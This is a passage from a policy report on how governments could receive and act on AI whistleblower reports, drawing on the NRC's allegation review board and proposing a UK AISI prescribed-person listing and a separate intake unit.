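An agreement to share reports does not settle who decides what to do with them. At the NRC, an allegation review board decides how to handle each safety concern reported by a worker or anyone else.

A senior manager chairs the board. The other members are an allegation coordinator, who keeps the file, and at least one person from the office that would have to act. If the concern involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and a lawyer should attend as well. If either misses the meeting, they have to review the decisions afterwards and say whether the board needs to discuss them again.

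The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, then assigns the work and sets a completion date. It can order an inspection or technical review, ask specialists elsewhere in the NRC for help, request information from the company, or refer the matter to another agency. When a claim of wrongdoing is too vague, staff should normally go back to the person who made it before asking the company about it. The chair makes the final decision, and the coordinator records the reasons.

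The NRC normally holds the first board meeting within 30 days of receiving the concern, or as soon as possible if there is an overriding safety issue. If the case is still open after six months, the board should meet again, and then about every four months. A busy official therefore can't neglect a report without breaking the NRC's own rules. The SEC had no comparable check when its staff set aside warnings about Madoff.

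A board for AI reports could include an evaluator from an institute, a lawyer from the attorney general's office and a coordinator. For the water-supply report, the evaluator might say that the simulation was realistic but that the model had received the network's passwords in advance. The lawyer would then know what to ask the company before drafting a nuisance claim. For the report of the missing test, the lawyer might point out that the company had promised in its framework to run a test of a certain length, so the evaluator would not need to spend a week measuring the model's skills. The lawyer should chair the board because only the attorney general's office can sue.

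Meetings about a report would cost $2,000 if five people each spent half a day on them at $100 an hour, which is again an invented rate. Testing the model would cost much more.

The main objection is that the NRC's board sits inside a single regulator that licenses nuclear plants and can send inspectors into them. A board of state lawyers and federal testers would have no common boss to settle disagreements, and confidentiality duties could prevent each side from showing the other its evidence. A 30-day deadline would also be too long for a model due out in ten days, so an AI board would need to meet within a day or two when a release was close. The NRC's procedures also let it reveal a person's identity when a wrongdoing investigation requires it. An AI board should tell employees at the start if it may have to do the same.

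### Naming UK AISI as a prescribed person

The simplest improvement in Britain would be to add UK AISI to the list of prescribed persons, so that the London colleague with the water-supply finding would not normally have to tell a manager first. Ministers signed the latest order changing the list on 28 April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026). It used the "made negative" procedure, under which an order becomes law without a vote unless either House rejects it. It took effect on 2 June, five weeks after signing.

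UK AISI would need staff to receive reports and publish an annual summary, but the direct cost would be small. If, hypothetically, the work took four people at £100,000 each, it would use 0.6 per cent of the institute's £66 million budget.

But companies might share less with an institute that officially invited complaints about them. Their lawyers might advise engineers to say less, even though a place on the list would not change the institute's research role. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research", according to UK Parliament records.

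Employees could also expect too much of UK AISI, because being listed would give it no new powers. Ministers should therefore decide which body will act when the institute confirms a danger. Otherwise, the change would make it safer for employees to send a warning, but no one would be more likely to act on it.

### A separate intake unit

Companies may worry less about complaints if the people who receive them do not also negotiate access to models. The NRC's allegation coordinators are a partial model for this. They keep the files and share them only with staff who need to know, while technical staff check the claims. An AI intake unit could work the same way and remind testers when an answer is overdue.

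The unit could also advise people on their legal protection before they put anything in writing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) includes this kind of advice among its main recommendations, along with enough staff and money to process reports.

Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, of whom between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Half made their first report outside their organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last report outside it. Many doubted that anyone would act. All of their warnings eventually succeeded, so the study can't show how often a report succeeds only because of good intake staff.

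AI workers seem to have the same doubts. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that every respondent to a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative had little or no confidence that government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. An intake unit that replied quickly and asked sensible questions would give insiders some reason to be more confident.

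A Californian unit of four would cost $1 million a year at the average cost per position in the SB 69 estimate. If it received 20 reports a year, each would cost $50,000, excluding any model testing. This cost per report is the main objection to a separate unit. Few companies build frontier models, so its staff could have little to do for months. They could handle reports about other kinds of AI in quiet periods, provided that a warning about a model due for release took priority.
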